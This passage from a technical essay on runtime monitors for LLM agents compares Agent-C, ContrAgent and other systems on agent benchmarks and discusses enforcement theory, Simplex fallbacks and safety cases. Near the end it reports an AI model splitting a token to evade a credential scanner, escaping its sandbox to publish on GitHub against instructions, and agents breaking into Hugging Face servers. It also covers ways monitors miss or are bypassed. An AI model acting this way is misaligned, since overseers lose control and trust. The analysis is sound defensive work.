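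Agent-C intervenes most directly in the model's generation. With an open-weight model, it can backtrack by discarding the last few tokens (the pieces of text that a model produces one at a time) and have the model continue differently. While a call is incomplete, though, the published algorithm checks only argument types. The solver tests the temporal rules once the call is complete. For models behind a commercial interface, Agent-C has to discard the call and prompt again. In an experiment on retail tasks with a small open model, backtracking wasted about 18 tokens per invocation and prompting again wasted about 257, with 100 per cent conformance for both methods.

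### Results on the benchmarks

The Agent-C paper evaluates the system on τ-bench, in which a second language model plays a customer of a shop or an airline. The benchmark has 115 retail and 50 airline tasks, and the paper adds 34 in which the customer wants something forbidden. In one, a customer demands a refund to a PayPal account although she paid by credit card. Claude Sonnet 4.5 attempted the refund, even though its instructions included the policy against it.

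Across all 199 tasks, Agent-C raised the share of runs that followed the policy from 77.4 to 100 per cent for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and from 83.7 to 100 per cent for GPT-5. More tasks also succeeded despite the restrictions. Claude's success rate on ordinary retail tasks, for example, rose from 76.5 to 80.5 per cent.

The same experiments included AgentSpec as a baseline. Its developers had built it for agents that execute code, act in physical environments or drive vehicles, not for customer service, and a rival team wrote the rules used here. With open-weight models, its conformance averaged 82.3 per cent, compared with 37.8 per cent for unguarded agents. With the largest of these models, AgentSpec completed slightly more airline tasks within the policy than Agent-C (38.7 against 35.8 per cent). Ordinary tasks took an average of 333 seconds without a guard, 409 with AgentSpec and 480 with Agent-C.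 These times include the agent's changed behaviour after a refusal, so the differences overstate how long the checks themselves take.

Xiao and colleagues tested ContrAgent on live agents with SOPBench, a set of customer-service tasks with written procedures. They used 280 tasks and the model Gemini 2.5 Flash:

| Method | Permitted tasks completed | Forbidden tasks blocked |
|---|---|---|
| No procedure given | 91% | 32% |
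| Procedure in the prompt | 64% | 94% |
| Second model as judge | 24% | 98% |
| ContrAgent | 90% | 98% |

The prompted model refused too many permitted tasks when procedures were long. It completed only 18 per cent of permitted tasks when the procedure had ten or more constraints. ContrAgent added a median of 0.135 seconds to a task, compared with 1.34 seconds for the judge.

On recorded SOPBench runs of the same model, ContrAgent caught only 54.7 per cent of the violations. At that rate, it should have raised the share of blocked tasks from 32 to about 69 per cent, not the reported 98. The recordings may contain harder cases, but the paper doesn't reconcile the two results. ContrAgent grew out of software from Sponsio Labs, where two of the paper's three authors work, so an independent replication would be useful.

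#### Two studies of the same recordings

Kekatos et al. and Xiao et al. both replayed runs from AgentDojo, a benchmark in which emails, web pages and other tool results contain planted instructions. Their results differ mainly because their monitors had different information.

Kekatos and colleagues used five generic rules, each of which requires an approval before a risky type of action. On runs of GPT-4o, the rules flagged 70.1 per cent of the successful attacks, but also 29.3 per cent of the harmless runs. In banking, they flagged 97.4 per cent of the attacks and 79.2 per cent of the harmless runs, because both the attacks and the legitimate tasks involve transferring money. Kekatos and colleagues conclude that these rules can select runs for human review but should not block actions. In 52.4 per cent of the successful attacks, an alarm came before the final harmful call, early enough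 that it could have helped.

ContrAgent's rule blocked a call if its target first appeared in a tool's output and was not on the list of legitimate targets for the task. On GPT-4o this cut the success rate of attacks from 47.7 to 11.1 per cent, stopping about 77 per cent of the attacks that had worked. It interrupted only one harmless task that the agent would otherwise have completed. But the list of legitimate targets came partly from the benchmark's reference solutions. Operators rarely know in advance every address an agent may properly write to, so false alarms would probably be more frequent in use. A version with rules learned from the attacks cut the success rate to 0.79 per cent, but Xiao and colleagues tested it on those same attacks and call the result a diagnostic.

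The contrast is sharper on R-Judge, a collection of 571 agent records that people have labelled safe or unsafe. The five generic rules caught 23.6 per cent of the unsafe records and raised false alarms on 16.3 per cent of the safe ones. Kekatos and colleagues take this as the limit of what structural monitors can do, since most of the unsafe records are harmful only in their content. ContrAgent caught 87.0 per cent, with false alarms on roughly 3 per cent of the safe records. Its contracts came from R-Judge's list of risks, and its predicates can match patterns in text. Monitors can therefore exceed the first result, at least with rules written for one benchmark. The ContrAgent paper describes no held-out part of R-Judge, however, so it is unclear how well such contracts would handle new records.

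STAC, the third collection that Kekatos and colleagues replayed, has 483 attacks assembled from calls that look harmless individually. The generic rules flagged the final harmful step in 71.8 per cent of these attacks. STAC contains no harmless runs, so it can't be used to measure the rules' false-alarm rate.

#### Tests of the framework itself

Ferrando tested whether different monitors can work together, using scripted actions and no language model. Six of the 34 requested actions were unsafe. Without a monitor, all six went ahead. Each monitor alone let two through, and the two together blocked all six without blocking a safe action. Ferrando also compared the temporal monitor with an independent program on every sequence of up to four events from a set of six, and all 5,910 verdicts matched. These experiments test the integration well, but they provide little evidence of how often real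 agents make unsafe requests.

### What 100 per cent conformance covers

Agent-C rejects any call after which no continuation of the run could satisfy the specification, so a completed run contains no call that broke the specification when the agent made it. If the experimenters judged the finished runs by the same specification, the algorithm guarantees the 100 per cent figure. The experiment is then mainly a useful check that the program works, and a larger benchmark would not make the figure more impressive.

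The figure also concerns the formal rules, which can differ from the policy in English. The shop's policy allows refunds only to the original payment method or to an existing gift card. The paper gives the formal version as:

```
state(payment_method_same(order_id, payment)) == true
|| contains(payment, "gift_card")
```

The second line accepts any payment identifier that contains "gift_card", without checking that the card exists or belongs to the customer. Unless another rule or the refund tool checks this, a refund to somebody else's gift card would conform.

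Some evidence in the trace comes from the agent itself. The policy requires the customer's explicit confirmation before certain changes, so the team added a tool called `action_confirmed`, which records the approval. If the agent decides when to call this tool, as it does with the other tools, it can misunderstand the customer, or never ask, and still satisfy the rule by recording an approval that nobody gave. A button that only the customer can press would provide better evidence.

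Agent-C does not check what the agent writes to the customer either. An agent that has properly opened an order could still describe it wrongly without affecting its conformance score.

The guarantee about whole runs applies only to runs that end in a state Agent-C classifies as safe. If the model stops before making a required later call, the run ends with an error. The proof also assumes that nothing else changes the tools' data during a check, which may not hold in a real shop, where a colleague might cancel an order between the check and the refund.

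An agent can conform perfectly to its policy without completing its tasks, for example by refusing every request. With Agent-C, GPT-5 completed 42.8 per cent of the airline tasks within the policy, up from 38.0 per cent without it but still less than half.

The finding of zero harm is more informative, because the team listed the harmful actions for each adversarial task by hand, separately from the rules. Without Agent-C, Claude Sonnet 4.5 carried out the harmful request in 29.4 per cent of the retail tasks. With Agent-C, no model did so in any of the 34 tasks. If the tasks are independent, that result is still compatible with a true rate of up to about 8 per cent, at the usual 95 per cent confidence level.

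ContrAgent's results on τ²-bench, a successor of τ-bench, show that violation counts need the same care. There was no task that Claude 3.7 completed without a violation in all four attempts. Almost all of its successful runs broke a rule against writing to the user and calling a tool in the same turn. A customer would hardly notice this, but it counted as much as an unauthorised refund. When Xiao and colleagues left that rule out, Claude 3.7 completed between 19 and 59 per cent of the tasks without a violation in all four attempts, depending on the domain.

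### Which systems have bounded memory and time

None of these systems offers the combination that Copilot provides, a limit on both memory and operations that follows from the source code:

| System | Time per event | Memory |
|---|---|---|
| AgentSpec | Depends on each condition: fixed for a threshold, not for a question to a model | Depends on what the conditions store |
| Agent-C | No practical bound: solver calls that stop after 2 minutes | Unbounded: it keeps the whole trace |
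| MonPoly in the offline study | Measured only: 52,000 to about 800,000 events a second | Measured at 8 to 14 MB, but unbounded for some rules |
| ContrAgent | Independent of the trace's length, apart from grounding; median 0.10 to 0.59 ms per call | No published figure; some predicates need stored tool outputs |
| AgenticRV | Measured for the framework, not for the monitors' own work | Depends on the monitors connected to it |
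| Copilot monitor for Rule A | Bounded number of operations | Bounded: one stored Boolean and its index |

Agent-C translates the rules and all past events into one formula and uses the solver Z3 to check whether some continuation could satisfy it. The solver reuses earlier work, but the formula grows with every call, and no useful limit on the solving time is known in advance. If Z3 doesn't find an answer within two minutes, Agent-C rejects the call. A slow solver therefore delays the agent and reduces the number of tasks it completes, but doesn't let a violation through.

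MonPoly's measured memory stayed flat when Kekatos and colleagues repeated the STAC log fifty times, but the longest of these logs had fewer than 20,000 events. A rule that requires storing every known payee still needs a table that grows with their number, for the same reason as Rule C.

ContrAgent comes closest to a fixed bound. For each contract, it stores the part that remains to be satisfied and updates it after every event instead of rereading the trace. This is enough for Rule A, but the rule used on AgentDojo depends on whether an address first appeared in a tool's output, so the system also has to store earlier outputs or at least the addresses in them. The paper does not report how much memory this takes.

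AgenticRV's deadline for each verdict limits how long the agent waits, but the monitor can keep computing after the deadline passes. An operator who needs a bound on the monitor's computing time has to connect a monitor that has one.

A Copilot monitor could be such a component, but neither these systems nor the other work on agents described so far uses Copilot. The Copilots that *AgentSpec* mentions are the Microsoft and GitHub assistants. The work described here is a small part of the literature, so someone may have tried it. There seems to be no technical obstacle for rules like A and B, but the wrapper would have to do all the string handling, and Copilot's bounds would cover only the part after it.

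### Events that never reach the monitor

A monitor judges only the events it receives, so it cannot tell apart two histories that look the same to it. Ferrando's experiment with approvals for incident reports shows what happens when part of the information is missing. Each report needed an approval for the same incident, and the approval and the report passed through different software interfaces. Of eight requested reports, six were unsafe:

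| What the temporal monitor received | Unsafe reports sent | Safe reports blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Both interfaces, with incident numbers | 0 of 6 | 0 of 2 |
| Both interfaces, without incident numbers | 1 of 6 | 0 of 2 |
| Only the reporting interface | 0 of 6 | 2 of 2 |

Without incident numbers, the monitor could not distinguish an approval for incident A from one for incident B. When it observed only the reporting interface, it received no approvals, so it blocked every legitimate report.

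Leaving out events that seem irrelevant can also change a verdict. If a rule accepts approvals from the last 6 steps and the wrapper stops forwarding diagnostic calls, the monitor counts fewer steps and can accept an approval that is more than 6 steps old.

For Rule A, the most likely missing event is an edit made outside the agent's tools. A colleague may push a change to the same repository, or a scheduled job may update a dependency. `ok` then stays true, and the monitor permits the deployment of untested code. A missing test result causes a false alarm instead.

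The operator can enforce Rule A without relying on observed edits. When a test run starts, the wrapper stores a hash of the source files, and if the tests pass, it marks that hash as tested. At deployment it computes the hash again and compares the two. The stored hash takes 32 bytes with a common hash function, and the comparison catches every change to those files, whoever made it. It also catches edits made during the test run if the tests and the deployment use exactly the files that the wrapper hashed. When the current state is available, checking it directly is generally safer than reconstructing it from events.

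#### What benchmark logs leave out

Recorded runs can lack much of the information that a monitor needs. In their offline study, Kekatos and colleagues searched three benchmarks for the events that their rules need. They found no approvals in 6,899 AgentDojo runs, six in the 483 STAC attacks and two in the 571 R-Judge records. None of the three benchmarks contains real timestamps or records the system's state before and after a call.

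This explains why the generic rules raised so many false alarms. A rule that permits deletion only after an approval bans deletion altogether if no approval can ever appear. Kekatos and colleagues acknowledge that a list of risky keywords would have given the same verdicts on AgentDojo.

Where the logs did contain useful history, the rules improved. Compared with flagging every bank transfer, the rule that flags only transfers to unknown payees reduced alarms on harmless banking runs from 44 to 24 per cent, while detection of attacks fell from 79.2 to 70.0 per cent. The harmless set was small, with only 25 runs, but the number of false alarms also fell for 20 of 22 models and rose for none. (A monitor should take such history only from lookups that the agent itself made, because an attacker can write text that resembles a record.)

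Better logging alone would not have supplied the approvals. In AgentDojo, the user writes one message at the start and never gets another turn, so there is no opportunity to approve a proposed action. τ-bench was a useful comparison because its policies tell the agent to ask first:

| | AgentDojo | STAC | τ-bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| User messages per run, on average | 1.00 | 2.61 | 7.08 |
| Runs with an approval before the critical action | 0% | 0.6% | 52.5% |

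τ-bench records customers' approvals, but as sentences such as "yes, go ahead" rather than calls to an approval tool. Something has to interpret these sentences before a rule can use them.

Kekatos and colleagues propose that every event carry twelve fields, including the time, the object of the action, the recipient, an approval number, a session number, and the state before and after. The program around the agent usually has this information when it makes the call. Operators who plan to monitor an agent later would benefit from recording it from the start, because they can't recover a missing approval number from an old log.

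### Rules that language models draft

Companies usually write their policies in ordinary language, and translating them into temporal logic takes training, so two of the teams had a language model draft the rules.

In the Agent-C study, Claude Sonnet 4.5 translated the policies from English into Agent-C's specification language. In a test of these drafts on the ordinary retail tasks, Qwen3-8B, a small open model, reached 100 per cent conformance and completed 42.1 per cent of the tasks, the same results as with human-written rules. The drafts differed from those rules and tended to include redundant checks.

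The equal completion rate shows that the drafts did not block much more than the originals. It is weaker evidence that the drafts forbid everything they should, because a missing rule shows up only when an agent tries to break it, and this test did not include the adversarial customers. One policy and one model are also a narrow basis for the paper's view that models can replace expertise in the language.

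Xiao and colleagues turn each requirement into a formula in two steps. A model first translates the requirement into a formula with placeholders. Ordinary code then connects the placeholders to ContrAgent's fixed list of predicates, so the formula cannot contain a predicate that the system is unable to evaluate. The system translates the finished formula back into English for a person to review. Other programs check whether each contract can be satisfied and whether any contracts conflict. For example, these programs report a conflict if one contract permits at most five calls to a tool and another requires more than seven.

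These checks find contradictions but not omissions. For τ²-bench, the library contains 37 rules that ContrAgent can decide from tool names, arguments and the order of calls. It leaves out rules that depend on facts in the company's database, so a run with no reported violations may still have broken one of those rules. Xiao and colleagues used only libraries that people had inspected and left the correctness of fully automatic drafts to future work.

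Translating a formula back into English can also hide a mistake. For Rule A, a model might draft a formula that requires a passing test at some time before each deployment. In English this becomes "deploy only after the tests have passed", and a busy reviewer could easily accept it without noticing that the condition about the last edit is missing.

Testing the draft on slightly altered runs would reveal the omission. Kekatos and colleagues tested MonPoly this way, though with rules they had written themselves. They took runs with known verdicts, moved an approval outside its time window, changed an identifier or inserted an irrelevant event, and checked whether the verdict changed when it should. MonPoly was right in all 780 cases, which confirms that it evaluates formulas correctly. The same method can test a draft if somebody who knows the policy supplies the expected verdicts. For Rule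 A, the run "edit, pass, deploy" complies, and inserting an edit just before the deployment must produce a violation, but the faulty draft would accept both runs.

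## What the system does when a monitor reports a violation

A monitor detects that an action broke a rule, or would break it if carried out, but other software has to enforce the rule, for example by refusing the action. With Copilot, the operator writes the trigger function and the wrapper that enforce it, and the proof of the generated code covers neither.

When a monitor on a machine such as a drone raises an alarm, the controller has to react. For example, it can hand control to a much simpler, verified controller that shuts the system down safely (Schwenger, 2020, *Monitoring Cyber-Physical Systems*).

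### What a monitor can enforce by halting the agent

The simplest reaction is to stop the program. Schneider (2000), in *Enforceable Security Policies*, analyses mechanisms that watch a program's steps and terminate it when the next step would break a rule. He proves that such a mechanism can enforce only safety properties, which are rules whose violations no later event can undo. It observes a single run, so it cannot enforce rules about sets of runs. It also cannot allow a violation that a later step might repair, because it cannot predict later steps and the program might stop before the repair.

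Halting the agent also cannot enforce some safety properties, because time keeps passing after the agent stops. For example, if somebody must answer every approval request within 20 minutes, a monitor can detect a missed deadline, but stopping the agent does not prevent it.

If the deadline is 20 of the agent's own steps, the monitor can enforce the rule by halting the agent after the nineteenth. The agent never breaks the rule, although nobody has answered the request. Refusing a single action would not work, because whatever the agent did instead would also count as a step.

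### What suppressing and inserting actions adds

In *Enforcing Non-safety Security Policies with Program Monitors*, Ligatti, Bauer and Walker (2005) study a stronger kind of monitor called an edit automaton. It can suppress an action the program requests or insert one the program did not request. They require enforcement to be sound, meaning that the resulting run always obeys the rule, and transparent, meaning that a run that already obeys the rule keeps its meaning.

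For Rule A, which allows deployment only if the tests have passed since the last edit, the wrapper can respond to an untested deployment in several ways:

| Response | Effect on the deployment | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Halt the agent | It never happens | The agent abandons the rest of its task |
| Refuse the call and tell the agent why | It can happen later, after a passing test | The agent may keep retrying |
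| Run the tests first | It goes ahead if they pass | The call takes as long as the tests |

All of these responses are sound, and none of them affects an agent that tests before it deploys. The last is the most convenient for the agent. Although the wrapper can insert a test run, it cannot guarantee that the tests pass, so it needs one of the other responses for when they fail.

Edit automata can also enforce some rules that are not safety properties. Suppose every batch of changes to a company's accounts must end with an audit entry. A run with changes but no entry yet breaks the rule, but adding the entry would repair it. A monitor that can only halt the agent has to stop it at the first change, in case no entry ever follows. An edit automaton can hold the changes back, let the agent continue as if they had gone through, and release the batch when the entry arrives.

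Ligatti and colleagues prove that this method works for every reasonable renewal property. A rule is a renewal property if an infinite run is valid exactly when infinitely many of its beginnings are valid. It is reasonable if the empty run is valid and a program can decide whether any finite run is valid. The method fails for the rule that the agent must eventually release every file it locks. An agent can obey this rule while always locking the next file before releasing the last one. It then always has at least one file locked, so the monitor would hold everything back forever.

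Holding actions back also works only if nobody needs their results in the meantime. In an example from Ligatti and colleagues, a monitor cannot pretend to send an email, wait for the program to receive the reply, and then decide not to send it. Similarly, if a monitor only pretended to deploy a website, a coding agent would find out as soon as it opened the site and saw the old version. It is usually better to tell the agent that the action was refused, as *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents* does by giving the model the reason.

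### The Simplex architecture

An aircraft cannot halt in flight, so engineers give it a safe fallback. The Simplex architecture combines an untrusted controller that performs well, a simpler verified controller, and a decision module that switches from the first to the second when safety is at risk. Nagarajan, Kannan and colleagues write in *ASTM F3269* that Seto and colleagues proposed the term in 1998 and that Sha applied the idea to aerospace in 2001 as "using simplicity to control complexity".

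In a ground-collision avoidance system for aircraft, the pilot flies until a crash is imminent, and then an autopilot takes over. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021) describes the fallback as a fixed manoeuvre, a roll followed by a pull upwards. The manoeuvre cannot complete the pilot's mission, but it is simple enough to verify.

The system must switch to the trusted fallback controller while that controller can still keep it safe. *A Distributed Simplex Architecture for Multi-Agent Systems* (2020) calls a state recoverable if the trusted controller keeps the system safe from that state onward. An aircraft one metre above the ground in a steep dive is no longer recoverable, even though it has not crashed.

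Let T be the time from the dangerous change to the moment the fallback takes control, and let R be the time until the system stops being recoverable if the untrusted controller does its worst. The requirement is

T = detection delay + switching time < R

If the system is d metres from the edge of the recoverable region and approaches it at no more than v metres per second, R is at least d/v. The decision module must therefore switch while d is still greater than v × T.

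Suppose a drone flies at up to 20 metres per second towards a boundary it must not cross and can brake at 5 metres per second squared. From full speed it needs 40 metres to stop, so the edge of the recoverable region is 40 metres before the boundary. The monitor may wait 0.1 seconds for its next sample and needs 0.05 seconds to compute, and the switch takes 0.25 seconds. In those 0.4 seconds the drone covers another 8 metres. The monitor's threshold for triggering the switch must therefore be more than 48 metres before the boundary, although the rule only forbids crossing the boundary.

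At 10 metres per second, the same calculation gives 14 metres. A fixed threshold of 48 metres would interrupt a slow drone 34 metres too early, so a margin based on the worst case causes false alarms in ordinary cases. The decision module can reduce these false alarms by recalculating the threshold from the current speed. In a related method from *Towards Safe Path Tracking Using the Simplex Architecture* (2025), the decision module predicts the state one control period ahead and switches if that state would be outside the safe region.

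Control can also return to the untrusted controller too soon. If the drone resumes its old course as soon as it is back inside the threshold, it may immediately trigger another switch to the trusted controller. The design in *Towards Safe Path Tracking* therefore returns control only after the trusted controller has stabilised the system.

A system may have several fallbacks. *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (2026) describes a decision module that considers only the fallbacks for which it can certify recovery under current conditions. It picks the one with the fastest recovery to minimize the time the high-performance controller is out of use.

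### What the aviation standard requires

The standards organisation ASTM has turned this architecture into a standard for drones, F3269. The current edition, *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Behavior of Aircraft Systems* (2021), covers functions that were not developed to the usual aviation standards, including machine learning. It surrounds them with four components that do need evidence of meeting those standards: an input manager that checks incoming data, a safety monitor, a switch and at least one recovery function.

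Several of its requirements have a plausible counterpart for software agents:

| What the designer of a drone must do | Counterpart for an agent |
|---|---|
| Develop all four components to the level of assurance that a safety assessment sets | Audit the wrapper and the undo scripts as well as the monitor |
| Account for every delay from sensor input to completed recovery | Count the time to reverse a deployment, not only the time to detect it |
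| Use the system only where a monitor and a recovery function both work | Withhold tools whose harmful effects the wrapper can neither block nor reverse |
| Detect and handle failures of the components | Decide in advance what happens when no verdict arrives |

Nagarajan and colleagues, who worked on this edition, explain that the components need the same level of assurance as the function they protect against. If an autopilot failure could be catastrophic, its monitor and fallback must meet the strictest level too.

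ASTM treats false alarms less strictly. It only recommends that designers set the monitor's threshold to keep the false alarm rate acceptable, and leaves the acceptable rate to the aircraft's specification. It also advises against using the architecture to make up for a poorly designed function.

### "Do nothing" as a fallback for agents

Software agents have an easier fallback than aircraft because, for many tool calls, doing nothing is safe and needs no second controller. If the wrapper refuses to deploy new code, the old version keeps running, and if it holds an email, the recipient waits.

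Halting an agent is not safe in the middle of a task that passes through a broken state. Suppose an agent is moving a million customer records from an old database table to a new one. Each call copies 1,000 records and then deletes them from the old table. A rule allows at most 400 write calls per session, so the wrapper halts the agent when it requests the 401st. The agent has kept the rule, but 400,000 customers are now in the new table and 600,000 are still in the old one. Any program that reads only one table will miss some of them. Schneider's result guarantees that halting enforces the rule, but it does not guarantee that the system is left in a working state.

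Here the fallback has to be a script that either finishes the migration or copies the records back. Somebody must write and test it before the migration starts, and it needs its own credentials in case the operator revokes the agent's. If other programs have already changed records in the new table, a script that restores the old versions would lose those changes.

There are better ways to design the migration. The wrapper can compare the 1,000 calls the migration needs with the limit of 400 and refuse it before the first call. The database can run the whole migration as one transaction, which takes effect completely or not at all, so halting the agent cancels it. If that transaction would block other programs for too long, the agent can copy everything first, check the complete copy, and only then delete the old records. A halt during the copying leaves the old table intact.

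*Safe CPS from Unsafe Controllers* (2021) describes a variant of Simplex that does not require a fallback controller proved correct in advance. The variant stores a sequence of fallback commands and relies on checks during the run. As a more general precaution, a wrapper could similarly release each step of a risky task only if a stored, tested script can restore a safe state from the point that step would reach.

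A script cannot recall a message that somebody has read, or restore deleted data that has no backup. In these cases R is zero, so any monitor that reacts afterwards is too slow, and the check has to come before the action. Xiao and colleagues place their checks at the tool call for this reason.

An operator can sometimes make R longer. If the mail system holds every outgoing message for 30 seconds, a monitor that needs two seconds can stop a message before it leaves, but a person who needs ten minutes cannot. The wrapper can also replace each deletion with a move to a folder that it empties after 30 days. In Ligatti and colleagues' terms, the wrapper suppresses the deletion and inserts the move.

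### When the monitor itself fails

*Restart-Based Fault-Tolerance* (2017) points out that a Simplex system is safe only if the decision module and the trusted controller run correctly in every control cycle. An operating system fault that crashes either one removes the protection. An agent's monitor has the same weakness, and its failure can be hard to notice, because a Copilot monitor that has crashed doesn't call its trigger function, just as a working one doesn't when the action complies.

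The wrapper should release an action only after a positive reply. If it calls `step` directly, a normal return from the function is that reply. A monitor in a separate process should send an explicit reply that includes the number of the call it answers. Otherwise, a late "allowed" for one call could release the next.

When the monitor doesn't reply in time, the wrapper can block all actions or allow them all. Suppose an agent performs 10,000 actions a day, one of which is a real violation, and the monitor is down for 10 minutes a day. About 70 actions fall within each day's outage. Blocking them delays the agent's work and may leave an interrupted task in as bad a state as the half-finished migration. Allowing them lets through a violation about once every 144 days, if violations and outages are independent.

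If the agent keeps running when its monitor crashes, an attacker who can cause the crash will act during the outage, so crashes and violations are not independent. If the agent stops when the monitor crashes, the attacker can halt the agent's work, which may be what the attacker wants. Schneider requires the monitor to be isolated from the program it watches. For a coding agent with a shell, this means at least that the monitor runs under an account whose processes and files the agent cannot access.

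Many operators would probably prefer a mixed policy that blocks deployments and payments during an outage but lets the agent read files. This works only for rules that do not depend on what the agent has read. Under the rule "send nothing outside the company after reading the salary file", if the agent reads the file during the outage, the monitor has no record of it and will later approve the forbidden message. After a restart, the monitor should therefore treat the outage like any other gap in the trace.

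### The arithmetic of handing alarms to a person

A common response to an alarm is to ask a person, and ASTM allows a human to serve as the recovery function. Whether this works depends mostly on how rare real violations are.

Take the same agent, with 10,000 actions and one real violation a day. Suppose the monitor catches every violation but also raises an alarm on 1 per cent of harmless actions:

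- False alarms per day: 9,999 × 0.01 ≈ 100
- True alarms per day: 1

Fewer than 1 in 100 alarms is real, even though the monitor correctly passes 99 per cent of harmless actions. If each alarm takes three minutes to review, the reviewer spends about five hours a day on them. A person who has just dismissed 80 false alarms may well dismiss the real one too, so the system as a whole could miss violations even though the monitor detects them all.

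The false-alarm rate would have to fall to about 1 in 10,000 for half of the alarms to be real. The monitor in the example already catches every violation, so it cannot raise the proportion of real alarms by catching more.

Adding rules makes the problem worse. Schneider shows that when several monitors run in tandem, an action must satisfy all their rules. If each of twenty rules wrongly flags a different 0.05 per cent of harmless actions, together they flag the 1 per cent in the example.

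### False alarms from an exact monitor

A Copilot monitor with correct inputs makes no mistakes about its rule, but it can still raise false alarms. People usually write a rule to prevent some harm, and the rule often covers harmless actions as well. For example, an agent breaks Rule A if it corrects a spelling mistake in a help file after the tests have passed and then deploys. The monitor's report is accurate, but the reviewer will count it as a false alarm because the edit could not have affected the code.

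Schneider describes the same effect in general terms. Enforcing a stricter rule than the intended one also enforces the intended one, but it may forbid harmless runs. At the extreme, a rule that forbids every run prevents all violations but also stops the system from doing any work. A faster or more thoroughly verified monitor would raise the same alarms, so the remedy is to change the rule.

For Rule A, the operator could stop counting changes in the documentation folder as edits, which would remove the alarm about the spelling mistake. But if the build process copies a configuration example from that folder into the product, an untested change to the example could then reach customers without an alarm.

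## What a monitor can contribute to the decision to let an agent act alone

Once Rule A raises few enough false alarms to be useful, the operator can ask whether a person still has to approve every deployment. Letting an agent act without that approval is called autonomous execution. The operator can grant it for one kind of action at a time, and a monitor can supply evidence at each stage.

### From recordings to live permission

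The easiest way to gather evidence is to run the rules over recordings of past sessions. A mistake in the monitor does no damage on recordings, so the operator can try a draft of Rule A on a year of sessions and examine every alarm. Some alarms will come from documentation changes that shouldn't have counted as edits. Comparing the results with the repository's history will also reveal edits that the wrapper didn't recognise.

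A recording shows only what the agent did when nothing stopped it. Suppose the agent deployed untested code at step 40 of a recorded session. The replay shows that Rule A would have blocked the call, but the rest of the recording doesn't show what the agent would have done next. It might have run the tests, given up or looked for another way to deploy.

To find that out, the operator has to rebuild the environment and run the agent again with the monitor on. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a test of this kind. The company had paused internal use of a model trained for long-running tasks after the model misbehaved. It then added new safeguards and reran a small set of the environments in which the misbehaviour had occurred. The safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions, and OpenAI judged all the missed ones to be of low severity.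 A rerun can differ from the original because the model's choices are partly random and the reconstruction is imperfect. If the model behaves well in a rerun, that run doesn't test whether the monitor can detect misbehaviour.

At the next stage, the agent does new work in a sandbox, or with a person approving each risky call, while the monitor records its verdicts. In a simulated environment, the wrapper can test a call before committing it. Kekatos and colleagues, in their work on agents for military staff, apply each proposed call to a copy of the simulated world and commit it only if the rules permit the result. A planner that did not know the policy reached a forbidden state in most missions without this check and in none with it. After a refusal, it still reached a permitted outcome about four times out of five. That last figure indicates whether the agent remains useful under the rules,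 and recordings cannot provide it.

When a person approves the calls, the operator gets two judgements on every request and can learn from the disagreements:

| | Monitor permits the call | Monitor reports a violation |
|---|---|---|
| Person approves | Agreement | The rule is too broad, an input is wrong, or the person overlooked something |
| Person refuses | A rule is missing, an input is wrong, or the person is too cautious | Agreement |

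The calls that the person refuses and the monitor permits matter most, because they would go through once nobody is checking. Agreement between the person and the monitor is weak evidence if the person approves everything without reading it. The operator can test for this by occasionally inserting a request that the person ought to refuse.

At the last stage, the agent acts alone within one class of actions. Ordinary code should be able to recognise the class, such as deployments of one web application to one server, or refunds below 50 euros. The monitor stays on, and the wrapper stores the permission as one more bit:

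allowed now = no revocation now, and (granted now or allowed before)

This is Rule A's recurrence, with a grant replacing the passing test and a revocation replacing the edit. The operator decides which events revoke the permission. Alarms, a missing reply from the monitor and a change to the tools should all revoke it. So should a new version of the language model, because the earlier evidence concerns the old version. The operator may not control when the model changes. Kekatos and colleagues note that military users receive models as purchased components, which vendors update on their own schedule.

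### Five premises

Safety-critical industries present such evidence in a safety case. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, define this as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. For a monitored agent, the core of the argument is that the system will prevent a particular harm, provided that:

1. a rule covers the harm;
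2. a monitor can check the rule with the memory and time available;
3. every relevant event reaches the monitor;
4. the monitor's verdicts are correct;
5. the response comes in time.

To show that a rule covers the harm, somebody who knows the business has to list the ways the harm could happen and compare the list with the rules. Past incidents and disagreements from the approval stage will add to the list. A rule often fails here because it describes the form of an action instead of its effect. In an example from OpenAI, its long-running model tried to recover other systems' private solutions from an evaluation server. A scanner blocked the attempt because it detected an authentication token. The model then split the token into two fragments, disguised them and reassembled them at runtime, so the complete token never appeared as one string. The scanner's rule covered one way of writing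 a credential and did not cover the harmful act, which was using it.

The operator can check much of the second premise before the agent runs. A monitor generator identifies formulas that can never produce a verdict, and Copilot's compiler fixes the amount of memory the monitor uses. A load test measures the typical running time, and a worst-case analysis gives an upper limit when the deadline is hard. The premise fails for Rule D, which sets no deadline for an answer, and for Rule C if nothing limits the number of credentials.

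It is harder to establish that the monitor sees every action. One test is to compare its record with an independent one. If the deployment server logged 40 deployments last month and the monitor received 38, two bypassed the wrapper. In one experiment by Kekatos and colleagues, three tools for placing records produced a restricted effect without going through the rule meant to control it. OpenAI had a larger gap in observation in July 2026, when agents in an internal cybersecurity evaluation escaped their isolation and broke into servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI was not running its misalignment monitors in those evaluations, according to Diario TI's *OpenAI*.

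To show that a monitor's verdicts are correct, the operator needs the kinds of evidence that NASA required for its drone monitors, as well as tests of the monitor's inputs. In a second experiment by Kekatos and colleagues, the verdict was wrong because a forged authorisation satisfied a rule that bound the agent itself.

The response comes in time if the system can detect and stop an action before the harm becomes irreversible. Drills can measure how long detection and stopping take. An incident with OpenAI's long-running model shows how little time there may be. The model was working on a public benchmark for training a small language model in as few steps as possible, and it was told to post results only to Slack, a workplace messaging service. It spent an hour finding a hole in its sandbox and then published its results on GitHub, a public site for code. OpenAI quickly closed the post,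 but other participants had already read it, and six later record submissions cite it.

An operator who is 95 per cent sure of each of the five premises may be only 75 per cent sure that all five hold, because the doubts can add up.

None of the premises mentions how the language model reasons. In *Watchdogs and Oracles*, Ferrando (2025) gives this as a reason to use runtime verification with such models, since nobody can verify their internal reasoning but a monitor can check their observable behaviour. Ferrando adds that certification frameworks would have to change before evidence from a running system could be accepted as a complement to traditional evidence.

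### What a clean record proves

Suppose the agent has completed n runs without a violation. If each run breaks the rule with probability p, independently of the others, the chance of n clean runs is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95 per cent upper limit on p is the value for which this chance is only 5 per cent:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

For large n, the solution is about 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is close to −3. Statisticians call this the rule of three.

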